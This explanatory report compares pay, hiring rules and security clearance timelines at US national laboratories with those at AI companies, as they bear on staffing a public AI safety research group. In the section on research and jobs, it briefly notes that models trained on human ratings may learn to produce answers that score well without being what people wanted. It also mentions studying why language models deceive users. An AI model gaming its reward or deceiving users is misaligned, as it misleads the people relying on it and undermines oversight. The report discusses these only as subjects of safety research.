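# Machine learning talent, pay and research culture at US national laboratories compared with AI companies

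## What are the national laboratories, and whom would a safety research group there need to hire?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Several began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Together, the laboratories now maintain nuclear warheads, run particle accelerators, sequence genomes and test batteries. According to DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the department operated the world's three fastest supercomputers as of September 2025: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. DOE bought them for high-performance computing (HPC), the use of supercomputers for very large calculations, traditionally physics simulations. All three rely on graphics processors, the type of chip that AI developers also use to train their models. Some people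 have proposed that the laboratories host public research on AI safety.

A common objection is that the laboratories could not hire or keep the researchers a safety group would need. The strength of this objection depends on the laboratory, the job, and who employs the staff, because the employer determines which pay rules apply.

### Who employs the staff

DOE owns the sites and the machines, but at 16 of the 17 laboratories a separate organization, the operating contractor, runs the laboratory and employs its staff. The contractor may be a university, as at Lawrence Berkeley, a nonprofit such as Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest, or a company that several institutions set up for the purpose. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a partnership of Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California.

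The arrangement dates from the 1940s. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), the government used contracts to control the production of bomb material while still drawing on the professors and industrial firms that had made the bomb possible. Recruitment was also a factor. Many people believed then, as many do now, that federal inflexibility makes it hard to recruit and keep scientists, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background paper for Congress on the legal category to which the 16 laboratories belong. Because contractors run the centers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply there.

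Federal salary scales do not apply to most laboratory researchers, because they work for contractors. A computer scientist at Argonne, for example, is employed by UChicago Argonne, LLC and is not a civil servant. The Department of Energy (DOE) has about 15,700 federal employees, while its contractors employ more than 95,000 people at its laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites. DOE still limits how much of a contractor's payroll it will reimburse.

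The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has sites in Pittsburgh, Morgantown and Albany, Oregon. The government operates it directly, and its staff, equivalent to 696 full-time workers in fiscal 2023, are federal employees.

*Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* requires the University of California, the contractor that operates Lawrence Berkeley, to "attract, develop, and retain an outstanding work force". The government reimburses the salaries. For the year that began in October 2025, the university can earn a performance fee of at most $10.9 million, which is under one percent of the roughly $1.23 billion in estimated costs on which the parties based the fee. The fee therefore gives the university very little money of its own to recruit with.

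These contracts tend to last. Gallo notes that federal procurement rules encourage long relationships, partly to help the centers attract good staff, and that Pacific Northwest has operated under the same contract since 1964. But DOE sometimes changes the operator, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems.

### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons and keep them reliable without test explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, oversees these laboratories. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that about 1,800 federal employees oversee some 55,000 contractor employees at the laboratories and weapons plants.

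DOE's Office of Science oversees another ten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Most research at these open-science laboratories is unclassified. Other DOE offices oversee the last four, mainly for work on energy and cleanup: Idaho, Savannah River, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory).

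The table compares three laboratories of each kind. The headcount for Sandia National Laboratories is from September 30, 2025, and includes students and postdoctoral researchers. The other headcounts are for fiscal 2023 and come from a set of laboratory profiles that begins with Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025). All are full-time equivalents. The last column is based on fiscal 2025 spending in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). Basic research there means work done to gain knowledge, with no particular use in mind.

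| Laboratory | Kind | Main site | Operating contractor | Staff | Basic research as share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Weapons | Albuquerque, New Mexico | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 16,320 | 4% |
| Los Alamos | Weapons | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Triad National Security | 11,591 | 8% |
| Lawrence Livermore | Weapons | Livermore, California | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 9,291 | 6% |
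| Oak Ridge | Open-science | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | UT-Battelle | 6,467 | 46% |
| Argonne | Open-science | Lemont, Illinois | UChicago Argonne | 3,994 | 19% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Open-science | Berkeley, California | University of California | 3,804 | 91% |

The three weapons laboratories are considerably larger employers, with about 37,000 people in total, and spend nearly everything on applied research and development. Given Argonne's 19 percent, however, "open" and "basic" should not be treated as the same thing. A better sign of openness may be the number of outside scientists who use the equipment: 16,350 at Berkeley and 7,135 at Argonne in fiscal 2023, against 1,109 at Los Alamos.

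The difference between weapons and open-science laboratories matters to a safety research group mostly because it affects whom the group can hire. Work with nuclear weapons information requires a Q clearance, which normally only US citizens can get, while most jobs at an open-science laboratory require no clearance. Two of the three big machines, Frontier and Aurora, are at open-science laboratories, so a group could be near one without joining a weapons laboratory. The weapons laboratories also do unclassified research, so individual jobs at the two kinds of laboratory differ less clearly than the institutions do.

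### The research and the jobs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well at its task. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior by studying its internal computations. In 2024, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second, simpler network to break the internal activity of their model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of separate patterns. One pattern became active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This second step was important because it showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote and didn't merely accompany the topic.

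Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A standard example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The company's earlier model, GPT-3, was trained to continue text and often did not follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. It then trained a second model to predict those rankings, and trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, a model trained this way may learn to produce answers that score well but are not what people wanted, and a lot of later alignment research deals with that problem.

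Both examples required full access to the weights. Researchers outside the company that made a model have such access only if the company releases the weights.

A group that did this sort of work would need people for five jobs, though in a small team one person may do two of them:

- A research scientist picks a question about a model, designs the experiment and works out what the result means.
- A research engineer writes the code that trains, alters or records the inside of the model, and makes it run fast enough to be of use.
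- A computing-cluster engineer keeps thousands of processors working on one job, and finds the fault when they stop.
- An evaluator designs and runs tests of what a model can do, and of what it does when it has a reason to misbehave.
- A research lead decides which problems the group takes on, judges whether results are sound, and trains the junior staff.

The laboratories already employ some of the people such a group would need, engineers who run some of the largest clusters anywhere, though those clusters mostly run simulations. Research engineers are also among the people the Department of Energy wants. Its AI strategy gives priority to hiring and keeping data scientists, machine learning engineers, AI ethics and policy experts, and specialists in cybersecurity and AI integration. That list covers the federal workforce, not the contractors' staff, and doesn't include interpretability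 or alignment researchers.

A laboratory with a large technical staff may still lack experienced safety researchers. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) reports that 19 percent of its staff work in computing and another 8 percent in cybersecurity, and that 2,275 of its regular employees hold doctorates. Few of those doctorates can be in a field as young as safety research. A safety group might have only 20 members in a workforce of 16,000, and the hard part is finding the two or three who have done the research before.

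The number of experienced research leads in technical AI safety is more likely in the low hundreds than in the thousands. Stephen McAleese, who added up staff organization by organization, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide, including junior staff, worked full time on technical AI safety, twice his estimate for 2022. If teams have six to ten members each, roughly 60 to 100 people were leading one. The field has probably grown since, and the count would be higher if it included university research on neighboring subjects, such as the robustness of image classifiers.

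### The Genesis Mission

DOE is already spending heavily on AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. DOE leads it, with Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, as director, and the White House science adviser coordinates the participation of other federal agencies. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a partnership of laboratories, companies and universities, and a shared platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. By October 2026 the first year's cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's awards went to projects such as a simulated twin of a fusion device and software that would let particle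 accelerators run themselves. Projects like these apply AI to science and may bring machine learning engineers to the laboratories, but training a model on accelerator data does not teach an engineer how to find out why a language model deceives its users.

### The objection

The strongest form of the objection is that a safety group is worth little without a lead who has done the research and can tell a good problem from a bad one. Perhaps a hundred people qualify, and most of them could work at an AI company, with far higher pay and access to the newest models. A laboratory would ask them to earn less, work mostly on models that others have released, and put their papers through an official review. A weapons laboratory would also require citizenship and a clearance, and could also mean moving to New Mexico. A candidate would have to accept all of these conditions, and if just four of them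 each eliminated half of the remaining candidates, about six of the hundred would be left.

Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, made a similar case about her own workforce to a House subcommittee in March 2023. According to GAO's summary, she said that NNSA and its contractors recruit from a limited pool of people whose skills other industries also want, that many experienced employees had left for better-paid or more attractive work, and that the citizenship rule shrinks the pool further. She was discussing nuclear weapons work, but her argument also applies to AI researchers, probably with more force, because AI companies compete harder for them than most industries do for weapons engineers.

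However, even in the weapons workforce, GAO found that NNSA's contractors generally met their planned staffing levels from fiscal 2018 through 2022. A site can meet its overall target and still fail to fill its hardest posts, so this is weak evidence about hiring in a rare specialty. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that research personnel at all 41 federally funded centers fell from 102,712 in fiscal 2024 to 96,266 in fiscal 2025, but this does not show that researchers left the national laboratories. Twenty-five of those centers are not DOE's, one of the 25 (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) cut its research spending by 14 percent that year, and the statisticians estimated numbers for centers that did not report any.

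The objection is also open to doubt because it multiplies the four conditions together as if they were independent. A researcher who cares enough about public work to accept lower pay may well accept publication review too. Argonne and Oak Ridge usually don't require the clearance. A single group needs one or two leads, so the objection holds only if almost everyone in the pool would refuse, rather than just most of them.

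## How much less do laboratories pay, and which rules set the limit?

Before equity, a laboratory pays a machine learning scientist between a quarter and a half of what an AI company pays an interpretability researcher. Equity makes the difference several times larger. Federal law explains less of this gap than one might expect, because the legal limit on how much the government can reimburse a contractor for a salary is far above what laboratories pay their scientists, and DOE relaxed the rule that had mattered most in 2025.

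### What laboratories and companies offer

In 2026, the National Laboratory of the Rockies advertised a fixed-term post in Golden, Colorado, titled *AI Researcher*, at $83,600 to $150,500 a year. Applicants need a doctorate, a master's degree with three years of experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. They must also have led projects, and experience with large language models is an advantage. The work is on energy and the physical sciences, but a safety group would want about the same experience in a research scientist.

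Laboratories in California pay more. Around 2025, Lawrence Livermore's advertisements for experienced machine learning staff ran from roughly $140,000 to $215,000.

Anthropic advertised salaries of about $315,000 to $560,000 for interpretability researchers in 2025. OpenAI advertised roughly $300,000 to $450,000, plus equity, for alignment and safety researchers that year. The Rockies range is about 27 percent of Anthropic's at both ends, and Livermore's is around 40 percent. Company salaries have probably risen since 2025, so comparing them with 2026 laboratory pay may understate the gap.

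I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

Anthropic's range covers several levels of seniority and the Rockies range only one grade. A laboratory would also put a research lead in a higher grade than that. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would close a gap this large.

Equity is harder to compare because companies rarely publish their grants. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large grants can pull up an average, so the typical employee probably received much less. The shares may also lose value before their owner can sell them. But many current and former OpenAI staff have already turned shares into cash, selling about $6.6 billion worth to investors in October 2025.

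A laboratory safety group that wants an interpretability researcher competes mainly with companies' advertised salaries and ordinary equity grants, so the most famous offers are a poor guide to what it would have to match. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, but Meta was recruiting a small number of people to build its most capable models.

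### The federal salary ceiling

The salary ceiling for civil servants is low, but it applies to very few laboratory researchers. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, has a maximum of $197,200 in 2026, even in the most expensive cities, according to Kupor's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (2025), a memorandum from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000 at agencies whose appraisal systems count as certified under OPM's rules, and up to $209,600 at other agencies. Salary, bonuses and most other payments combined are generally limited to $253,100, or $292,300 for senior staff under a certified system.

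Among the laboratories, these ceilings would affect a safety group only at the federally staffed National Energy Technology Laboratory.

Federal agencies can ask for an exception called critical position pay for AI researchers, among others. The post must need an extremely high level of expertise, and the agency may add only as much pay as it takes to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. OPM loosened the procedure in August 2026 (Kupor, 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). Agencies can now request salaries up to $253,100 without showing "exceptional circumstances", and OPM's director can approve more after consulting the White House budget office. Previously, the president had to approve each salary above that level in writing.

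The law limits critical position pay to 800 posts across the government at one time. In May 2026 the president approved up to 400 of them for staff who work on national security investment programs, at salaries of up to $400,000. If agencies fill all of those, 400 remain for everyone else. A $400,000 salary is well within Anthropic's advertised range, so the government can evidently pay a company-level salary when it chooses to. One research lead at the National Energy Technology Laboratory might qualify, but ten researchers probably would not. Kupor notes that agencies have used the authority sparingly.

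### The reimbursement cap

At the other 16 laboratories, federal law caps how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse to the operating contractor. The cap does not limit the salary itself, according to the White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview*. A contractor may pay more if it covers the difference from other sources.

Congress set the cap at $487,000 in a 2013 law. It rises each year with the Employment Cost Index, the Labor Department's measure of what wages and benefits cost employers, and reached $671,000 in 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014*. For 2026, Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, applied the legal formula themselves, because the Defense Contract Audit Agency had not published the figure in December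 as it usually does. The index rose from 167.0 to 172.905 in the year to September 2025, so the calculation is:

$671,000 × (172.905 ÷ 167.0) ≈ $694,700, which rounds to $695,000.

The figure is therefore a consultancy's calculation, though the formula leaves little room for error.

The cap covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some benefits together. A Livermore scientist on $215,000 earns less than a third of the cap. Even a salary of $560,000, the top of Anthropic's 2025 range, would be $135,000 below it. The cap would limit pay only if a laboratory tried to offer cash in place of the equity a company gives.

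The law also allows exceptions for the kind of people a safety group would want. An agency head can make "narrowly targeted exceptions" for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. The White House budget office must report any exceptions to Congress. Agencies may be reluctant to use this power. When the 2013 law was new, the Defense Department could already make exceptions to its own contractor caps but had apparently never done so, according to Nextgov's *Lower contractor compensation caps now law* (2014).

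Some laboratories' contracts also set a limit lower than the national cap. The Department of Energy's *Special Contract Requirements*, written in 2025 for the next contract to run the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, limits the refund for any subordinate's salary and incentive pay to the amount the government refunds for the laboratory director's base salary. If that amount were $500,000, the contractor would have to cover $50,000 a year for a researcher paid $550,000. The contracting officer, the federal official in charge of the contract, can approve exceptions for individuals in unusual circumstances.

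### The Compensation Increase Plan

Until 2025, the main control on laboratory pay was the Compensation Increase Plan, the yearly plan for how much an operating contractor could raise salaries. Gonzalez (2024), *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, gives DOE's last detailed instructions before the change. They are still useful because the test of reasonable pay they were based on still applies.

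The contractor began the process by matching its jobs to similar jobs in salary surveys and comparing its salaries and benefits with those in the market. The relevant market was firms of the same size, industry and location that did similar work for customers other than the government.

The contractor next proposed a budget for raises. WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, had forecast that employers would increase their salary budgets by 3.8 percent in fiscal 2025, and DOE told its contracting officers to expect plans of about that size. DOE could still approve a larger budget, but the contracting officer might ask Deloitte, DOE's consultant, to examine the plan. The contractor also had to show that it could afford the raises within its operating budget, and DOE officials checked whether later budgets could cover them.

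A 3.8 percent budget for raises leaves little room to lift a small group to company pay. A division of 100 people who earn $150,000 each would have $570,000 for raises. Giving ten AI researchers $50,000 more each would bring them to only $200,000 and leave $70,000 for the other 90 people, or about $780 each.

The plan had some ways around this. Promotions and adjustments had separate money, and adjustments could include retention pay for a particular type of job. A contractor could aim to pay above the middle of the market for jobs that its policy classed as critical skills. Contracting officers could also approve one-time funds for recruitment, retention or performance bonuses, though a bonus fund that continued past one fiscal year had to meet further criteria.

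Some laboratories' contracts also limited bonuses. At Los Alamos, the contract wording that DOE replaced in early 2025 capped the whole fund for incentive pay at 2.0 percent of total salaries, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification No. P00195* (2025). If the laboratory's 11,591 staff earned an average of $120,000, the fund could have reached about $28 million, far more than a ten-person group would need. But the laboratory would have had difficulty justifying giving a large share of it to ten people.

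Federal cost rules do not treat attrition, or the share of candidates who accept job offers, as evidence of what pay is reasonable. Gonzalez acknowledges that DOE managers may consider both when they judge what a mission needs. But even a laboratory that loses every candidate to Anthropic needs market data to justify higher pay to an auditor, and salary surveys tend to lag behind a field as small and new as interpretability.

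### What DOE changed in 2025

In March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to remove pay and benefits requirements not mandated by law or regulation, unless DOE needs them to track its pension liabilities. His order, *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (2025), keeps the federal cost rules and yearly audits. In a follow-up notice, *PF 2025-31 Revisions to Employee Compensation* (2025), DOE told contracting officers to put a new pay clause into contracts by June 30, 2025.

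The new standard clause, the Department of Energy's *DOE-H-2001 Employee Compensation* (2025), requires a contractor to have a documented pay system that it applies consistently and that the contracting officer accepts. The clause no longer mentions the Compensation Increase Plan. The contractor reports on pay and benefits each March, and auditors review the costs each year. If the contractor cannot justify a salary, DOE may refuse to reimburse some or all of it.

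Under this change, the contractor no longer has to ask for permission but takes on a financial risk. DOE used to review pay plans every year and had to approve changes (Zhang 2025, *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories*). A laboratory can now move faster to offer an AI researcher a salary of $400,000, but the contractor may have to bear part of the cost if an auditor later finds the salary unreasonable. A cautious contractor might therefore keep its old pay scales. Kimberly Sawyer, the director of the Jefferson laboratory, predicted in a DOE press release that the change could cut the time needed to bring in key personnel by up to 40 percent, but the laboratories had no experience with the new clause at that point.

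The change has clearly reached some laboratories outside the weapons complex. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has the new standard clause in its contract. Brookhaven, an open-science laboratory in New York, replaced its pay clause after a May 2025 memorandum on the subject, according to the Department of Energy's *Modification No. 0311*. The Jefferson contract still refers to a Compensation Increase Plan, but describes it as the contractor's internal plan and requires the department's approval of individual pay only for named key personnel.

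It is less clear how far the change has gone at the weapons laboratories. A map in GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* shows that Wright's order covers NNSA sites. Pantex, the NNSA plant in Texas that assembles warheads, expected new contract instructions because of the order, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE National Lab and Nuclear Weapons Directors Voice Support*. But neither fact establishes that Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia can now set raises without NNSA's approval.

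### How long NNSA takes to review pay requests

Slow approval has been a separate problem for the weapons laboratories. When GAO audited NNSA in 2024, contractors needed approval for changes to pay or benefits that would raise costs, set a precedent or be highly sensitive. NNSA's guidance listed more than 40 actions that required approval or review, and up to nine officials or offices might have to review a request in addition to the contractor personnel branch.

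NNSA officials said they tried to decide on requests within 60 days, but one contractor's representative said a decision could take three to six months. Both may be right, because NNSA counted only from when it received an official request, and contractors sometimes discussed drafts with it before then. The personnel branch was also short of staff. NNSA did not formally track its review times, so nobody could check either figure against data. GAO recommended that NNSA start tracking them, and NNSA agreed.

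These delays concerned changes for whole workforces, such as paid paternity leave or a new pay package. A weapons laboratory could generally make one researcher an ordinary offer without waiting six months. It might have had to wait that long to create a special pay scheme for AI staff, and NNSA would have considered whether other sites would ask for the same thing. NNSA could be flexible under pressure, and in 2022 it authorized extra midyear raises after more staff began to leave.

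All six contractors told GAO that limits on the pay and benefits they could offer made it hard to compete. One representative said the contractor could match other employers' base salaries, but not their bonuses and stock options. Another said some candidates and staff had gone to employers with higher salaries and more generous benefits. Both were describing the nuclear weapons workforce as a whole, but for AI researchers there is a large gap in base salaries too.

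### What a ten-person group would cost

The table shows pay for a hypothetical safety group of two research leads and eight other researchers and engineers, using round figures based on the advertised salaries above. The laboratory salary for leads and the smaller equity grant are assumptions. The larger grant is OpenAI's reported average for 2025. The totals exclude benefits, computing and overhead (the charge a laboratory adds to a project for shared costs).

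| Basis of pay | Each of eight staff | Each of two leads | Whole group, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory salary | $150,000 | $220,000 | $1.64 million |
| Company salary | $400,000 | $550,000 | $4.30 million |
| Company salary and $500,000 of equity | $900,000 | $1,050,000 | $9.30 million |
| Company salary and $1.5 million of equity | $1,900,000 | $2,050,000 | $19.30 million |

A laboratory that matched companies' salaries, but not their other pay, would spend an extra $2.66 million a year. Every salary would be under the reimbursement cap, so the government could reimburse the full increase if the contractor could justify the salaries as reasonable and the director's salary did not set a lower limit.

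If a laboratory matched equity of $500,000 per person with cash, each of the eight staff would be $205,000 over the cap and each lead $355,000 over. The contractor would have to pay the total excess of $2.35 million a year itself, because the government would not reimburse it. At Berkeley, that is more than a fifth of the largest performance fee the University of California can earn. With $1.5 million per person, the excess would be about $12.4 million, more than the entire fee. DOE could make an exception to the cap, but it would then have to defend payments of about $2 million a year to individual researchers.

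### Pensions, job security and living costs

Laboratories offer good retirement benefits. In a 2025 advertisement for a *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)*, Los Alamos National Laboratory offers to match retirement savings up to 6 percent of pay and add another 3.5 percent, which is worth up to $20,900 a year on a salary of $220,000. The laboratory also offers extensive relocation packages, which lower the cost of moving but do not change the yearly comparison.

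Staff at Berkeley can earn a traditional pension from the University of California. Under the plan for recent hires, someone who retires at 65 receives up to 2.5 percent of their highest average salary for each year of service. Twenty years at $150,000 would bring about $75,000 a year for life, an income that would probably cost more than $1 million to buy from an insurer. Even after 20 years, the pension is worth less than OpenAI's reported average equity for a single year.

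DOE protects these benefits when it replaces a laboratory's operator. Under the new standard clause, existing employees stay in their pension plans or comparable ones, and the new contractor carries over their years of service. But a laboratory cannot freely improve its pension to attract researchers. Even after the 2025 reforms, DOE must approve benefit changes in advance if they increase its long-term liabilities.

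Job security is a weaker reason to choose a laboratory than it may seem. The AI post at the National Laboratory of the Rockies is for a limited term and comes without long-term disability insurance or tuition support. The same laboratory, under its former name, laid off 114 people in May 2025. The federal government can also hold down pay across the laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Reviewing and Approving Compensation Increase Plans* refers to a salary freeze that the energy secretary announced in December 2010. AI companies lay people off too, but a few years at a company salary may leave a researcher with enough savings to make a layoff less serious.

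Lower living costs make up some of the difference at certain sites. Prices around San Francisco are perhaps a quarter higher than around Oak Ridge, so $150,000 in Tennessee buys about as much as $190,000 in San Francisco. That is still less than half of a $400,000 company salary. Berkeley and Livermore staff don't have this advantage because they live in the same region as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

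### Would the rules or the budget stop a laboratory from paying more?

The budget need not prevent a laboratory from paying company salaries to a small group. The extra $2.66 million is about 0.2 percent of Berkeley's estimated yearly costs of $1.23 billion. The laboratory would have to find a sponsor willing to pay it, but the sum is small for a DOE program.

The main legal obstacle is the test of reasonable pay. Berkeley and Livermore have the best case because nearby AI companies compete for the same people. Argonne and Oak Ridge would have to persuade auditors that the relevant market for this work is national, or at least includes San Francisco. An auditor might also object that a public research laboratory and a company selling AI products are in different industries. But Gonzalez describes reasonable pay as comparable to pay in the labor market where a contractor competes for employees.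 For an interpretability researcher, that market plainly includes AI companies.

A laboratory's own pay structure may be harder to change than the federal rules. The National Laboratory of the Rockies considers seniority and "internal pay alignment" when it sets a new employee's salary, as most large employers do. If a 30-year-old interpretability researcher earns $400,000, a supercomputing engineer earning $160,000 may reasonably ask for more. About 3,100 people work in computing at Sandia, and giving each of them the $266,000 average raise from the ten-person example would cost roughly $825 million a year.

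A laboratory could limit this problem by paying company salaries only to the two leads. On the figures in the table, that would cost an extra $660,000 a year and keep both salaries under the national cap. The other eight would still earn laboratory pay, and the leads would still give up their equity. But a laboratory that can recruit the leads has the people who are hardest to find, and it can train some of the others.

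## How long does a security clearance take, and which AI jobs need one?

Most applicants wait about five or six months for a Q clearance, and most interpretability and alignment work would not require one. The US citizenship requirement is a bigger obstacle than the wait, because probably more than half of the leading AI researchers at American institutions grew up outside the United States. The weapons laboratories also have to turn away citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from unclassified jobs. Open-science laboratories can hire most foreign researchers after a check.

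### What the L and Q clearances allow

The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own clearances because nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which covers the design of the weapons and the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium inside them. Under DOE's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that governs these clearances, a Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data at every classification level and to the most sensitive nuclear material. An L clearance allows access to Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential, as well as to less sensitive nuclear material and other national security information up to Secret.

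A Top Secret clearance from another agency makes getting a Q faster, because DOE accepts other agencies' background investigations. The Q is not automatic, although GAO describes the requirements as similar. People who gave up a clearance less than two years ago can usually regain it without starting over, if their last investigation is under seven years old and no new concern has come up. A safety group could therefore fill a cleared post fastest by hiring someone who recently worked in defense or intelligence.

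### From job offer to access

Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* sets out the steps at one weapons laboratory. The applicant takes a drug test, proves their identity and fills in a long federal questionnaire. Sandia's clearance office then sends a request to NNSA. If NNSA approves the request, it asks a federal agency, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), to investigate the applicant's background. NNSA officials read the investigators' report and decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. They tell Sandia the decision but not the reasons for it.

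If adjudicators find nothing of concern under the national guidelines, they must grant the clearance. Otherwise they weigh how serious the problem was, how long ago it happened and how likely it is to recur. Dual citizenship alone does not count as a counterintelligence warning sign, which matters in machine learning because the field has many immigrants.

Refusals are rare. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Department's hearings office, said in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, though his office handles defense cases, not DOE's. And people who expect a refusal may not apply. For example, a 2026 job ad from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory requires outside hires to pass a drug test that includes marijuana, which is legal in California but not under federal law.

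A laboratory cannot complete these steps in advance, because DOE forbids clearances for unspecified future work or to build a pool of cleared staff. Livermore, for example, would not be allowed to clear ten safety researchers in case it later wanted them to test a model's answers to questions about weapons.

DOE can grant temporary access during an investigation, but only for urgent or exceptional needs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) limits such requests to "specific, mission-critical situations". A researcher who studies how language models work would rarely qualify.

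### How long the process takes

DOE's most recent detailed figures for contractor employees are in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). DOE sorts the cases into Top Secret and Secret, which roughly correspond to Q and L clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). The table compares these figures with older DOE figures and the newest figures for defense contractors, both from ClearanceJobs, a job site and news service for people with clearances. For 2025, the table gives the range of the monthly averages marked on DOE's charts.

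| Applicants | Cases counted | Days for Top Secret or Q | Days for Secret or L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE contractors, early 2018 | Fastest 90% | 385 | 177 |
| DOE contractors, fiscal 2024 | Fastest 90% | 144–174 | 82–98 |
| DOE contractors, 2025 | Fastest 90% | 153–187 | 93–110 |
| Defense contractors, September 2026 | All | 243 | 197 |

The wait for a Q clearance has roughly halved since 2018, when ClearanceJobs (2018) described the delays as a sign that DOE contractors found it hard to hire professionals promptly. The wait has changed little since ClearanceJobs reported the fiscal 2024 figures.

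The defense figure is higher partly because it includes the slowest cases. The Defense Department also has a backlog that DOE mostly avoids. Adjudication took 126 of the 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs. DOE adjudicates its own cases, and in 2018 that step took it 24 days at the Top Secret level.

However, DOE depends on DCSA's investigators. They cut the average time for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret-level investigations from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The number of pending investigations then rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by summer, so people who apply now may wait longer than the 2025 figures suggest.

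DOE's averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If the fastest 90 percent took 170 days on average and the rest took 500, the average for everyone would be only 203 days, although the slowest tenth would wait well over a year on average. If all ten members of a safety group needed Q clearances, the chance that at least one would be in the slowest tenth is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Researchers who have lived abroad or have family there are probably more likely to have slow cases, because investigators have more to check.

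These numbers are only a rough guide. They are four to six months old by the time they are published and reflect individual experience poorly, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). In December 2025, GAO found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate and that a third of it was off by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers.

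### Which AI jobs need a clearance

Almost no AI jobs at Berkeley Lab need a security clearance. The laboratory does not allow anyone to create, view or store classified information on its site. A few staff hold clearances for work with DOE or other agencies, and the deputy director has to approve each request.

The weapons laboratories have some posts that require a clearance and some that don't. Livermore's 2026 advertisement for a job outside machine learning uses the laboratory's standard wording, which says that the job requires a Q clearance and that the investigation starts after the laboratory has selected someone. Livermore's permanent machine learning posts have usually had the same condition, but many of its postdoctoral ones have not. Los Alamos also has uncleared posts, and people in them who need access for more than 179 days go through a separate identity check, according to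 the laboratory's *Uncleared Personal Identity Verification (UPIV)*.

In a safety group, the need for a clearance would depend on the task. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon needs a Q clearance, because the correct answers are Restricted Data. An engineer who maintains El Capitan also needs one, because the machine runs classified weapons simulations. A research scientist who studies deception in a model with public weights doesn't need a clearance for that work, because none of it is secret.

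The location of the group's offices could affect who needs a clearance as much as its research does. DOE does not let laboratories use clearances just to avoid escorting visitors, but a federal site manager can require one if people might come across classified information by accident. A group with desks in a secure building might therefore need clearances even for unclassified research. Livermore and Sandia's California site share an open campus outside the secure area, which would be a better place for the group.

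### Working while the investigation continues

New staff can often start on unclassified work while they wait for a clearance, if the employer has any. ClearanceJobs' *Working on Unclassified Work While Waiting for Clearance to Be Adjudicated* (2026) describes a candidate whose job offer from a national laboratory required a Q clearance, and whose employer had said to expect such work. Across government, about 80 percent of the people agencies vet start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half of the agencies had supplied data.

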